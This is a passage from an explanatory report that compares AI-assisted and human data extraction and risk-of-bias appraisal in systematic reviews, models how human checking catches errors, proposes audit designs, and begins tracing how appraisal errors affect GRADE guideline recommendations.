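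Adjudicators then compared the two versions of 9,341 data items without knowing which method had produced which version, so their opinions about AI couldn't sway them. Gartlehner (2025) describes the rules in the slides *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. Differences in style or length didn't count as disagreements if the facts matched. Where the facts differed, the adjudicators checked the article, corrected the reference standard if the human extraction was wrong, and graded the error. A major error was one that could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected.

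| | Claude with a human checker | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that the adjudicators had to judge subjectively whether two versions agreed and how serious an error was. They also had trouble tracking time consistently. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes, but it was slower in the review on nerve blocks, taking 85 minutes per study against 60.

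The advantage in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals (90.4% to 91.6% with Claude, 88.3% to 89.6% without) are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. But 35% of the items came from seven studies in one review, and a person who misreads one table can get a dozen items wrong. Intervals that allowed for this clustering would be wider and might overlap. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The published version concludes only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which fits the data better.

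The true error rates were probably higher than 9% and 11%. The adjudicators opened the article only when the two versions differed, so a mistake that appeared in both counted as correct. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because each shared mistake lowers both measured error rates equally.

The result depends on people taking time to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took an average of 4.5 minutes per article with the model alone, 64.5 minutes with the model plus human verification, and about 240 minutes with the traditional human method. Checking took up nearly all the time in the assisted method, so a team that wanted to go faster would mostly have to cut checking.

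### How many errors people leave behind

Many errors also remain after a second human reader is added. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, randomised 100 postgraduate students in China to start with ten drug trials or ten trials of other treatments, then swap. They had to extract four numbers from each trial: the size of each group and how many people in it had a particular side effect or complication. Afterwards, 43 randomly matched pairs compared their answers and discussed differences until they agreed.

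| | Before cross-checking | After cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with at least one wrong number | 64.65% | 44.88% |
| Other trials with at least one wrong number | 59.90% | 39.54% |
| Wrong numbers, drug trials | 36.31% | 24.07% |
| Wrong numbers, other trials | 34.14% | 20.81% |

Cross-checking all 20 trials took a median of 27 minutes, according to a longer preprint on the same experiment with the same title (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It cut errors by about a third, but pairs who had read each trial independently and discussed every difference still got more than a fifth of the numbers wrong.

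These students probably did worse than a professional team would. English wasn't their first language, and some had never worked on a systematic review. Those with experience made an error in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for the rest. Two earlier trials that Zhu and colleagues cite found much lower error rates. In one, by Buscemi and colleagues (2006), the error rate was 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with one extractor and a checker. In the other, from 2018, the figures were 15% and 16%. Checking a first draft is therefore nearly as good as doing the work twice, at least when a human wrote the draft.

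Published reviews aren't much more accurate. Zhu and colleagues summarise three large studies that found extraction errors in about two-thirds of meta-analyses (the pooled calculations in a review) and 85% of systematic reviews. However, one of the three, a 2005 study of Cochrane reviews, found that errors were common but had little impact.

How well a checked AI extraction compares with human work depends on which people are in the comparison group. An error rate of 9% is much lower than the students' rate, moderately lower than that of participants in the two earlier trials, and only slightly lower than that of the reviewers in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The studies also used different tasks and definitions of an error, so a team can't assume its own error rate is 11%, 15% or 22% without measuring it.

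### What newer tests add

Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) give the most cautious advice, which is not to use generative AI for evidence synthesis without human oversight. Their systematic review of 19 studies published up to January 2025, *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, found that the models got between 4% and 31% of extracted data wrong (median 14%) and between 10% and 56% of risk-of-bias judgements wrong (median 27%).

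They also rate most of the 19 studies at high or unclear risk of bias. Many researchers tested a model on a single review or a convenience sample of reviews. Some already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts to get the best performance, which would make the models look better than they are in ordinary use.

But the review, including its 14% figure, can't show whether AI is worse than people. In every extraction and appraisal test it covers, the researchers used the human answers as the standard, so the human error rate is zero by definition. Both ends of the extraction range come from one study of ten papers, in which Claude 2 had an error rate of 4% and ChatGPT 31%. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, attributes the gap mainly to GPT-4's trouble with PDF files at the time.

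Models do well in studies that don't assume the human answers are correct. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested an automated system, otto-SR, on 4,495 data points, with blinded adjudicators setting the reference standard. The system was 93.1% accurate with no human checker, and graduate-level researchers were 79.7% accurate. If this holds more widely, an AI's draft can be more accurate than the work of the person checking it, and the main risk might become checkers changing right answers to wrong ones.

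Newer general-purpose models still don't extract all data correctly. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had both models extract 48 items from each of eight studies of knee surgery in young people. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 items (82%). The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of items, but its breakdown adds up to 339 items, or 88.3%. No human worked from the models' output, so the test doesn't show how many errors a checker would have caught.

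Searches in December 2026 found no published results from two studies that would help answer this question. In *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) planned to randomise participants either to extract data with AI and check it themselves or to do ordinary double extraction. This is a demanding test for the AI because it compares one person using a model with two people. The other study, the 2026 protocol, compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 plus a human checker with two humans on 100 trials. Its adjudicator won't check items on which the two methods agree, so, like Gartlehner and colleagues' study, it will miss errors that the two methods share.

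### Does the result carry over to appraisal?

Many extraction errors are easy to settle. If a draft lists 61 people in the placebo group and the table in the article lists 59, the checker can correct it in seconds. A rating of low risk for allocation concealment is harder to check. The checker has to find the relevant passage, decide what it implies and judge whether it meets the RoB 2 standard. Even then, she may disagree with an equally careful colleague.

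The students' results may show the same difference. Cross-checking cut the share of trials with a wrong number from 52% to 30%, but the share with a number attached to the wrong group rose from 10% to 13%, which could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pairs concentrated on whether the numbers were correct and overlooked which group each number belonged to. A checker could miss the sentence about identical tablets in the same way.

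Models also do worse on items that are harder to work out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a 2026 validation study, the AI never got a study's country wrong but was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after a coronavirus infection participants had enrolled. If appraisal drafts contain more errors and checkers miss a larger share of them, both terms in the formula get worse.

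The two clinicians in Li and colleagues' study left 18% and 16% of ratings wrong, roughly twice the 9% error rate in data extraction. The study had no unaided group, so it is unknown whether they would have done better without the AI.

The argument from human error could be stronger for appraisal than for extraction, because people appraise studies so inconsistently, as the experiments by Minozzi and colleagues showed. In the Covidence trial, accuracy was similar with and without RobotReviewer. *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested extraction and appraisal together on 107 trials of complementary medicine. It reported accuracy of 95% or more for two models alone and 97% or more with human involvement. Those figures are far above what most teams have found for RoB 2, and they come from a single field, so they are weak grounds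 for expecting the same elsewhere.

Disagreement between people also makes the question harder to answer. Gartlehner and colleagues' adjudicators could usually check the article to see who was right. In appraisal, two expert panels may set different standards, and that variation would hide a difference of two percentage points between methods. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online collection of sourced claims, combining human and AI judgements may help with simple checklists, but the benefit falls sharply where a judgement depends on context. If so, answering the PEDro scale's yes-or-no items should be more like data extraction than applying RoB 2 is.

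### Equal accuracy, different errors

In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the AI-assisted and human-only methods differed by two percentage points in overall accuracy but disagreed on 22.8% of items, more than 2,000 in all. The assisted method missed less data but left more fabricated data, roughly 75 items against 47, even after a person had checked them. That difference is small and may be due to chance. Fabricated data can do more damage than missing data, though, because a statistician may notice a missing number, while an invented one goes straight into the analysis.

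Missed data made up about 60% of the errors under both methods, so omissions are hard to catch even in extraction. An extraction table has a cell for each item, so the checker can look for cells that are empty or marked "not reported". The signalling questions in an appraisal tool such as RoB 2 give some of the same help, but a language model usually answers all of them. Suppose a trial's investigators changed the main outcome halfway through, and only the registry records the change. The model's draft says that the analysis followed the plan and quotes the methods section, so nothing on the form prompts the checker to open the registry.

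A second model may not help a reviewer find errors. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave incomplete answers on 28 of the 384 items in Vivekanantha and colleagues' test, and most errors were omissions of minor details. A reviewer who checked only the items where the models disagreed would have skipped nearly all of those 28.

Errors can also be scattered or concentrated. Suppose two teams each appraise 100 trials and get ten wrong. In the first, several reviewers make mistakes in different domains, about half too strict and half too lenient. In the second, a model fails to flag the risk of bias when patients who know their treatment report their own pain, so it is too lenient in all ten trials where this happens. Both teams are 90% accurate, but the second makes every pain trial look better than it is. A human team can make the same mistake if everyone follows one bad rule, but with two independent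 readers there is some chance that one will object.

People working without a model might also have missed the flaws it leaves out, although the worry about omissions assumes they would have found them. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from November 2026, describes a test of 15 language models on trial reports with planted flaws, such as faulty randomisation. The reports came from a 2008 experiment in which 607 peer reviewers found 27% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half.

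The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. Finding flaws is also only part of appraisal. A model that listed every possible weakness would do very well on this test but would mark down sound trials, much as GPT-5-mini did when it treated missing information as a fault. But a reviewer working alone who finds a third of a trial's problems is also a weak safeguard. If current models generally miss as few flaws as they did on this test, checkers will have fewer omissions to catch but will have to judge a larger number of doubtful objections.

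## How can the checking be designed, and how would a team know that it works?

A review team can divide the work between people and models in several ways, and the choice largely determines which errors anyone can catch. The arithmetic supports having at least one person rate each trial without seeing the AI's answer, but the team then loses much of the time an AI draft would save.

### One person checks an AI draft

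In the simplest workflow, a model fills in the appraisal form and one reviewer checks it against the trial report, corrects it and signs it off. Three quantities determine how many errors remain: e, the share of AI ratings that are wrong; d, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects; and f, the share of correct ratings that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

errors left = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

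Forty trials with five domains each give 200 ratings. If e is 0.2, the draft contains 40 errors. A checker with d = 0.5 corrects 20 of them, and with f = 0.03 she wrongly changes about 5 of the 160 correct ratings. This leaves about 25 errors.

An error rate of 20% is slightly optimistic, since the models tested by Lai and colleagues and by Adam and colleagues had error rates of about 25% and 35.5%. A detection rate of 50% is also optimistic, since the two clinicians who checked TRoB-1's drafts missed more than half of the errors, though they introduced no new ones.

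As models improve, the spoiling rate, f, matters more. Checking reduces errors only while e × d is larger than (1 − e) × f. With the detection and spoiling rates above, the break-even point is an AI error rate of 5.7%. If a model is wrong only 3% of the time, its 200 ratings contain 6 errors. The same checker would correct 3 of them but spoil about 6 correct ratings, leaving about 9 errors. A team with a model that good might require a quotation from the trial report before anyone overturns a rating.

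When checking fails, it is probably because the draft left out a problem and the checker never thought of it. Suppose one checker misses 20 errors. A second checker who catches half of them would leave 10, but if the draft misleads both checkers, close to 20 will remain.

### People rate before they see the AI's rating

Reviewers can instead rate each trial from a blank form, lock their answers and only then see the AI's rating. Designs like this, which make people think about a case before they can take advice on it, are called cognitive forcing. This one can't save time, because reviewers do all the usual work and then read the AI's output, but it gives the team a second look at its ratings.

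Reviewers may still dismiss good advice or defer to bad advice. But the software has a record of their initial judgments, so the team can count the changes and examine each one.

Two 2026 reviews of vagus nerve stimulation, by largely the same team, show how much the reporting matters. The treatment stimulates a nerve linking the brain with the heart, lungs and gut. In *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, Balan, Graham and colleagues (2026) appraised six trials. They uploaded each article to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then reconciled the four sets of ratings in two rounds and wrote a consolidated draft for the authors to review.

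According to the methods section, two authors independently completed the full RoB 2 assessment before viewing the AI output. The abstract describes AI assessments that the authors "subsequently validated", which sounds like the draft-and-check workflow, so someone who read only the abstract would misjudge how much the final ratings depended on the models. The two authors agreed with each other on 29 of 30 domain ratings (96.66%). They call their agreement with the AI "substantial" but didn't calculate it.

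They did calculate it in the other review, *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition* (Balan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which covers five studies of people with Long COVID. Two authors again rated everything before seeing the AI output. The AI matched them on 76% of domain ratings (19 of 25) and 80% of overall ratings (4 of 5). The team discussed the disagreements and settled them by majority vote.

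This is more informative than "substantial", but Balan and colleagues don't report who was right in the six domain disagreements, or whether the authors changed any rating after seeing the AI's, so readers can't tell whether the models improved the review. The two authors agreed on every rating, which is rare with RoB 2. The rest of the team supervised them, so they may have been less independent than two reviewers usually are. Two of the five studies had no control group, and the authors rated these at high risk in two domains by rule, which guaranteed agreement on 4 of the 25 ratings.

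### The AI as second reviewer

A model could also replace one of the two independent reviewers. One person and the model would rate each trial separately, and a second person would see only the items on which they disagree.

Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, worked out how this would have gone with models from 2023 and 2024. They used existing human ratings made with three tools: PRISMA, a checklist for how fully a systematic review reports its methods; AMSTAR, the predecessor of AMSTAR 2; and PRECIS-2, which scores how closely a trial resembles routine care.

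| Tool | Accuracy of one person alone | Accuracy where person and model agreed | Items left for a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89–90% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 73–75% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

On the two checklists, the second person would have had to rate less than a third of the items in most cases. On PRECIS-2, which asks for judgements on a five-point scale, they would have had to rate nearly three-quarters, so the model would have saved little work. RoB 2 has factual questions like the checklists, but its ratings also require judgement, so the saving might fall in between.

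The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well this workflow performs. They cover only the items on which person and model agreed, which are probably the easier ones. The same two human raters also set the reference standard by consensus, so their ratings were judged against a standard they had helped to set.

The errors that go undetected are those that the person and the model both make, perhaps because the same sentence misled both or because neither had the registry entry. But at least the model's wrong answer did not influence the person.

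### The AI as a search for human errors

A closely related arrangement keeps both human reviewers. After they finish their ratings, a model rates the same trials, and the reviewers reopen every item on which its rating differs from theirs. This adds a little work to the ordinary method without removing a human safeguard. The main weakness is false alarms, where the reviewers reopen items they had rated correctly.

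Suppose two reviewers' agreed ratings are wrong 4% of the time, the model is wrong 20% of the time, and these errors are unrelated. Of 200 yes-or-no ratings, the reviewers get 8 wrong. The model flags about 6 of those, along with about 38 of the 192 correct ratings. The reviewers must therefore reopen about 45 items to find 6 errors, and after dozens of false alarms they may stop checking the flagged items carefully.

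*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines 108 disagreements between people and models across six software engineering reviews. These disagreements came from an earlier step, deciding from abstracts which studies to keep, and only 5 were traced to human error. Disagreements could reveal human errors much more often in appraisal, where the GPT-5 models had the better answer in 30% to 40% of the disagreements that researchers re-examined. If that rate held, checking the disagreements would be worth the time.

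### Several models, with people on the disagreements

The workflow that takes the least human effort has several models rate every item and sends people only the items on which the models disagree. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) tested this workflow on 2,514 abstracts with three older models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet).

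People first rated a calibration sample of 471 abstracts and agreed on the answers. The team then rewrote the prompt 22 times until GPT-4 did well on that sample, and gave the final version to two other models. All three models agreed on 402 of the 471 abstracts, and 5 of those verdicts were wrong. Under the workflow's stopping rule, people screen everything by hand if the unanimous verdicts fall short of a set standard on the sample. One of the four older datasets the team reanalysed would have failed this test.

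Hilkenmeier and colleagues count 1,458 manual decisions instead of 5,028. They count two raters for the calibration sample, but three people rated it. With the third person's ratings, the total is 1,929, still about 60% fewer than 5,028.

One reviewer later screened the 1,647 other abstracts on which the models had been unanimous and disagreed with 41 verdicts (2.5%). That is about twice the error rate in the calibration sample, as expected, because the team had tuned the prompt on that sample. Both rates are low, but three models can easily agree about most abstracts in a search because they are plainly irrelevant, and few risk-of-bias ratings are that clear.

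#### When models make the same mistakes

How many errors this workflow hides depends on whether the models tend to be wrong about the same items. For two models that each have error rate e on a yes-or-no rating, and whose errors have correlation r:

both wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

If each model is wrong on 20% of ratings (e = 0.2) and their errors are unrelated (r = 0), both are wrong on 4% of ratings. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, both are wrong on 12%. Across 200 ratings, that raises the number of shared errors, which no person will see, from 8 to 24. It also lowers the number of disagreements from 64 to 32. So when the models are more alike, people have fewer ratings to check and the models look more reliable, but more errors get through.

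Two models can both be wrong and still disagree on RoB 2's three-level scale. For example, one might rate a high-risk trial "some concerns" and the other might rate it "low". A person would then see that item, so the formula slightly overstates the problem.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, an education review by Eicher and da Silva (2026), contains a real case of correlated errors. They had Qwen and DeepSeek models decide whether full articles were eligible, then compared the decisions on 53 articles with one author's. Each model was wrong on five. The models agreed on 51 articles but were both wrong on four of those, each time excluding a study that belonged in the review. If their errors had been unrelated, they would both have been wrong on about 0.5 articles on average. Solving the formula for r gives a correlation of nearly 0.8. This estimate is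 rough because the sample is small and a single person set the answers, but the two models made mostly the same errors even though they came from different companies.

The models in the vagus nerve reviews probably had much in common too. All four in the Long COVID review were versions of Claude. In the review of hospital patients, two were versions of Claude and the other two were based on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One of the Claude models then merged the ratings. Items on which the models disagree deserve more attention, but people checking the merged draft may see only one confident answer. Balan and colleagues reduced this risk by asking for the merged draft to identify disagreements, and showing reviewers the separate ratings would remove it.

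Combining models doesn't reliably bring them up to human accuracy. When Woelfle and colleagues pooled several models' AMSTAR ratings and left 6% of the items to people, the pooled ratings were 74% accurate. They reached 89%, the level of a single human rater, only when people decided 84% of the items.

### What the workflows cost

An invented example lets us compare errors and workload. Suppose that on 200 yes-or-no ratings, a model is wrong 20% of the time and a person 10%. The error correlation is 0.5 between two models, and 0.2 between two people or between a person and a model. Whoever settles a disagreement gets it right nine times out of ten. The checker is the one described earlier, who catches half of the errors and spoils 3% of the right ratings. (For two raters with different error rates a and b, the chance that both are wrong is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).)

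| Workflow | Human work | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 200 ratings | 20 |
| Two people, no AI | 400 ratings, 29 disagreements to settle | 8 |
| AI drafts, one person checks | 200 checks | 25 |
| One person and AI rate separately | 200 ratings, 42 disagreements to settle | 13 |
| Two models, people settle disagreements | 32 disagreements to settle | 27 |

On these assumptions, a person checking an AI's draft leaves more errors than a person working alone. The checker would have to catch about 80% of the AI's errors, rather than the assumed half, to do as well as a person and an AI rating separately. Using two models is almost as accurate as having a person check every draft, and it requires about a sixth as many human decisions.

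Different inputs would change the ranking. If the model's error rate were 5%, for example, draft-and-check would leave about 11 errors. Nobody seems to have measured all these quantities for RoB 2 with a current model, so a team would have to estimate them from its own pilot. The result most likely to hold with other inputs is that independent ratings do better than a checked draft, but this depends on checkers missing many of the draft's errors, as the TRoB-1 clinicians did.

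### Aids to checking

Software can check a model's quotations by searching the trial report for each one. A program described by Woelfle and colleagues finds the passage most similar to the quotation, then counts how many characters it would have to add or remove to make the two identical. Words that appear only in the model's version count double, because the model may have invented them. A similarity score is more practical than requiring an exact match, since text extracted from PDFs often contains broken words and stray characters. But if a model drops the word "not" from a long sentence, the score barely changes even though the meaning reverses. Software that showed the reviewer both versions with the differences marked would be safer.

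Eicher and da Silva had a third model decide when two models disagreed about whether an article contained some piece of information. The third model could answer "yes" only if it quoted a supporting passage. This rule changed 347 of the 1,545 disputed answers from "yes" to "no" because the third model had supplied no usable passage. Eicher and da Silva don't report how many of those 347 "yes" answers were wrong, so the rule may also have removed some correct ones.

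Quotation matching would catch the invented sentence about sealed envelopes in the migraine trial. It would not catch the sentence on identical tablets, which appears in the report but is irrelevant, and it can't confirm that something is absent from a report.

The software could hide the proposed rating until the reviewer has confirmed the answers to the signalling questions behind it. For the migraine trial, she would first see only the question about concealment, the answer "yes" and the sentence about tablets. She should find it easier to notice that the sentence doesn't answer the question before "low risk" appears beside it. In the Long COVID review, Balan and colleagues required the models to answer the signalling questions and cite text for each judgement, and ROBOTO2 also displays these answers. Neither team tested whether this helps people find errors.

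Most software makes accepting a draft easier than changing it. To balance the effort, a form could require reviewers to paste in the sentence that convinced them before they can accept a rating. Free-text reasons would be easier to fake, because reviewers might just type "agree" after a few dozen ratings. None of the appraisal studies by Soboczenski, Jardim and their colleagues, or the TRoB-1 team, tested a rule like this. The TRoB-1 clinicians had to find the relevant passage before the model answered, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it helped.

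The case for extra checks on weak domains is stronger, because models are clearly worse at some items than others. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, OpenAI's o3-mini rated 33 articles on 22 risk-of-bias criteria, and its accuracy ranged from 81.8% to 100% depending on the criterion. Limited checking time is best spent on the criteria with the lowest accuracy. But the weak spots differ between models and tools, so a team has to find them in its own pilot. For example, randomisation was the worst domain for o3-mini-high but one of the better ones for GPT-4o.

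**Asking the model to check itself** does little to improve its answers. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, had three models extract data from 58 trials, including facts about randomisation, concealment and blinding. On those risk-of-bias items, the models found an average of 73% of the information. Having each model review and revise its own answers raised this to 75%, and merging the three models' answers raised it to 76%.

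A list of the documents that the model received would be easy to add to any of these aids. If the list contains the article but no protocol or registry entry, the reviewer knows straight away that the model has not checked whether the trial's investigators changed the main outcome.

### Finding out whether the checking works

A team that adopts one of these workflows still has to find out how well its own people and model perform. ARISMA, a proposed standard by Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), sets out the records this would require. One is a validation matrix, which lists the evidence a team needs before it may use AI output at each step of a review. For appraisal, the team would compare the AI's answers with validated human judgements item by item, and a reviewer would sign off the result. The team would also keep an error ledger of every important failure, such as an invented data point or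 an unexplained change after a model update.

Under ARISMA, a team retests the model when its version changes, someone edits the prompt, the kind of studies changes, or people override a larger share of the AI's answers. Moghaddam and Alipour revised the proposal after video calls with 21 experts. The calls were meant to find gaps in it, not to test whether teams that follow it make fewer errors.

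#### Random audits

The most direct test is for an independent assessor to rate a random sample of trials from a blank form, without seeing the draft or the final rating. The sample usually has to be larger than people expect. Even if the auditor finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Here n is the number of ratings audited, and "plausible" means that a clean audit would still happen at least one time in 20.

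| Ratings audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If an audit of 50 ratings finds no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be almost 6%. In a review with only 200 ratings, the limit is slightly lower, but the 150 unaudited ratings could still contain as many as ten errors.

A random sample may also contain very few of the ratings that matter most. In Adam and colleagues' study, people had rated only 25 of 1,007 items "probably high" risk, so an audit of 50 random items would include about one of those. A team that wants to know whether it is missing serious problems should draw extra items from the trials where it most expects to find them, and report the results for those items separately.

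An auditor may disagree with a rating simply because they interpret RoB 2 differently, so the team should count a disagreement as an error only when the documents confirm it, for example when a quotation doesn't exist or a registry entry contradicts the rating.

#### Seeded errors

Audits measure how many errors remain, but not what share of the AI's mistakes the checkers catch. A team can estimate that share by secretly putting known mistakes into a few drafts. The software has to restore the original answers afterwards so that no planted error reaches the published review.

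Suppose the team plants 20 errors and the checkers catch 12, or 60%. If the checkers also corrected 18 of the AI's own errors, the AI probably made about 30, and about 12 remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 4 and 32 of the AI's own errors. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones.

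Seeding drafts with deliberate mistakes works better when it is repeated across several reviews than when it is used to judge the checking in one. The results accumulate, and knowing that any draft could contain a planted mistake may keep the checkers alert. The team should tell them about the practice in advance, or they may reasonably feel tricked.

#### Checking time and overturn rates

Software can record how long each check takes and whether the reviewer opened the trial report. If a reviewer's checks get faster over a project, she may have improved with practice or stopped checking carefully. The second explanation is much more likely if she never opened the reports.

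The share of AI ratings that people overturn is just as ambiguous. In the example with 200 ratings, the expected overturn rate is ed + (1 − e)f, or 12.4%. Suppose it drops to 5% halfway through the project. The model's error rate may have fallen from 20% to about 4%, in which case 5% of the final ratings are wrong. Or the model's error rate may be unchanged, but the checkers now catch 13% of its errors instead of half, in which case almost 20% of the final ratings are wrong. The team could tell these cases apart by seeding a few errors.

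ARISMA requires a new test only when the override rate rises. That is a sensible way to notice that a model has got worse, but a fall in the rate is the warning sign for over-reliance. A team worried about its checkers should therefore investigate both rises and falls.

### Does full checking use up the time saved?

If people have to verify every rating against the trial report, an AI draft may not save enough time to be worthwhile. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, the AI rated 33 articles in 3 hours 40 minutes for less than $6, while two people took about 40 hours and cost about $650. But this compares an unchecked draft with finished human work, so it leaves out the time needed for checking.

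AI saves less time once people check its work. In the study of 107 complementary medicine trials by Lai and colleagues, an assisted appraisal took 5.9 minutes and a conventional one 10.4. That would save three hours over 40 trials, which is useful but small for a project that lasts months. A randomised trial of data extraction, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found that assistance cut the time by about 23%, but the confidence interval ran from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. Adding audits, seeded errors and written reasons could easily use up savings of this size.

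The best reply is that checks don't all have the same value. Suppose that 24 of the 40 errors in the 200 ratings are in 60 ratings from weak domains, and the other 16 are spread over 140 ratings from strong ones. Using the same checker as before:

| What the reviewer checks | Checks | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| Weak domains only | 60 | 29 |
| Everything | 200 | 25 |

The 60 checks in the weak domains remove 11 errors, while the other 140 remove only 4. If the reviewer also uses some of the time she saves to check the weak domains more carefully, and catches 80% of the errors there instead of half, 22 errors remain, fewer than if she checked everything at the original standard.

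In risk-based sampling, a team checks every rating that is likely to be wrong or that would do a lot of damage if it were, and only a random sample of the rest. The team might fully check all weak domains, every item on which two models disagree and the trials with the most influence on the pooled result. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend something similar for abstract screening, concentrating on borderline cases, but they haven't tested it.

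In the example, however, risk-based sampling leaves all 16 errors in the strong domains. If most of those errors are judgements that are too lenient, they could matter more than the errors it removes. Risk-based sampling also conflicts with ARISMA, which requires a reviewer to approve every final risk-of-bias judgement and allows random audits only for simple descriptive facts, such as the country where a study took place.

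The team also has to know in which domains the model is weak before it decides which checks to skip. This requires a pilot in which people rate perhaps 20 or 30 trials without AI and compare their answers with the model's. For a review of 40 trials, that pilot would be most of the work, so the team might as well appraise the rest by hand. Risk-based sampling makes more sense for reviews with hundreds of trials, or for groups that use the same model and tool across many reviews.

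## How does a wrong appraisal change a health guideline?

A wrong rating changes a guideline if it shifts the estimate of a treatment's effect, or the panel's certainty about that estimate, enough to change what the panel recommends. Many wrong ratings don't. If a model is too lenient about a large trial with an unusually good result, the panel can end up making a strong recommendation instead of a cautious one. The same mistake about a trial that agrees with the others may not change the recommendation.

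Risk-of-bias ratings first matter in the meta-analysis. Some teams pool only the trials at low risk of bias. Others pool every trial, then run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation without the high-risk trials to see whether the result changes. If a reviewer accepts an AI draft that wrongly rates a trial low risk, the trial stays in both calculations. The two results then agree, and the team may conclude that bias made no difference even though it never removed the biased trial.

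### From ratings to certainty

The next step is GRADE, which reviewers apply to each outcome separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the certainty rating for five reasons, by one level for a serious concern and two for a very serious one, as in the review *Effects of music interventions on disorders of consciousness*.

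| Reason | The concern | Example for a migraine drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the trials may have skewed the result | Patients could tell which tablets they were taking |
| Inconsistency | The trials disagree and nobody can explain why | One trial finds a large benefit and another finds none |
| Indirectness | The trials don't quite match the question | The guideline is for teenagers, but the trials enrolled adults |
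| Imprecision | There are too few data to pin down the effect | The benefit could be anything from zero to three days a month |
| Publication bias | Disappointing trials may never have appeared in print | All the trials are small and the manufacturer paid for them |

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of GRADE, explains how to use the ratings of individual trials to decide on the first reason. The team classes each trial as low or high risk overall, then looks at how much weight each group carries in the meta-analysis and whether the two groups found similar effects.

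| Situation | Trials used for the estimate | Lower certainty for risk of bias? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk trials dominate | All | Usually yes |
| Enough low-risk evidence, and the two groups differ importantly | Low-risk trials only | No |
| Enough low-risk evidence, and the two groups agree | All | No |

They suggest defining "dominate" as either more than 65% of the weight or at least 55%. The last row reflects the idea that a trial at risk of bias may not actually be biased. If flawed trials and sound trials give the same answer, the flaws probably had little effect on the results.

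An error in a single domain may not affect this table. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that required at least one, two and three high-risk items, respectively, to class a trial as high risk. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable. Core GRADE has no category between low and high risk, so a team that uses RoB 2 has to count "some concerns" as one or the other. The clinicians who checked TRoB-1's drafts left some items at low risk that experts had called unclear. Those errors don't change a trial's overall rating if the team counts unclear items as low risk.

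In the last step, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits of a treatment clearly outweigh its harms and burdens, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. A drop from moderate to low certainty therefore tends to matter more than a drop from high to moderate.

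### Five trials and one repeated mistake

Suppose five trials compare a migraine drug with placebo, and patients regard one fewer migraine day a month as the smallest benefit worth having. In the two largest trials, the drug tasted bitter and the placebo didn't, so most patients could tell which they were taking. They also counted their own migraine days in diaries, so both trials should be rated at high risk of bias. The AI drafts a low-risk rating for both, citing the fact that the staff who collected the diaries were blinded, and the reviewer accepts it.

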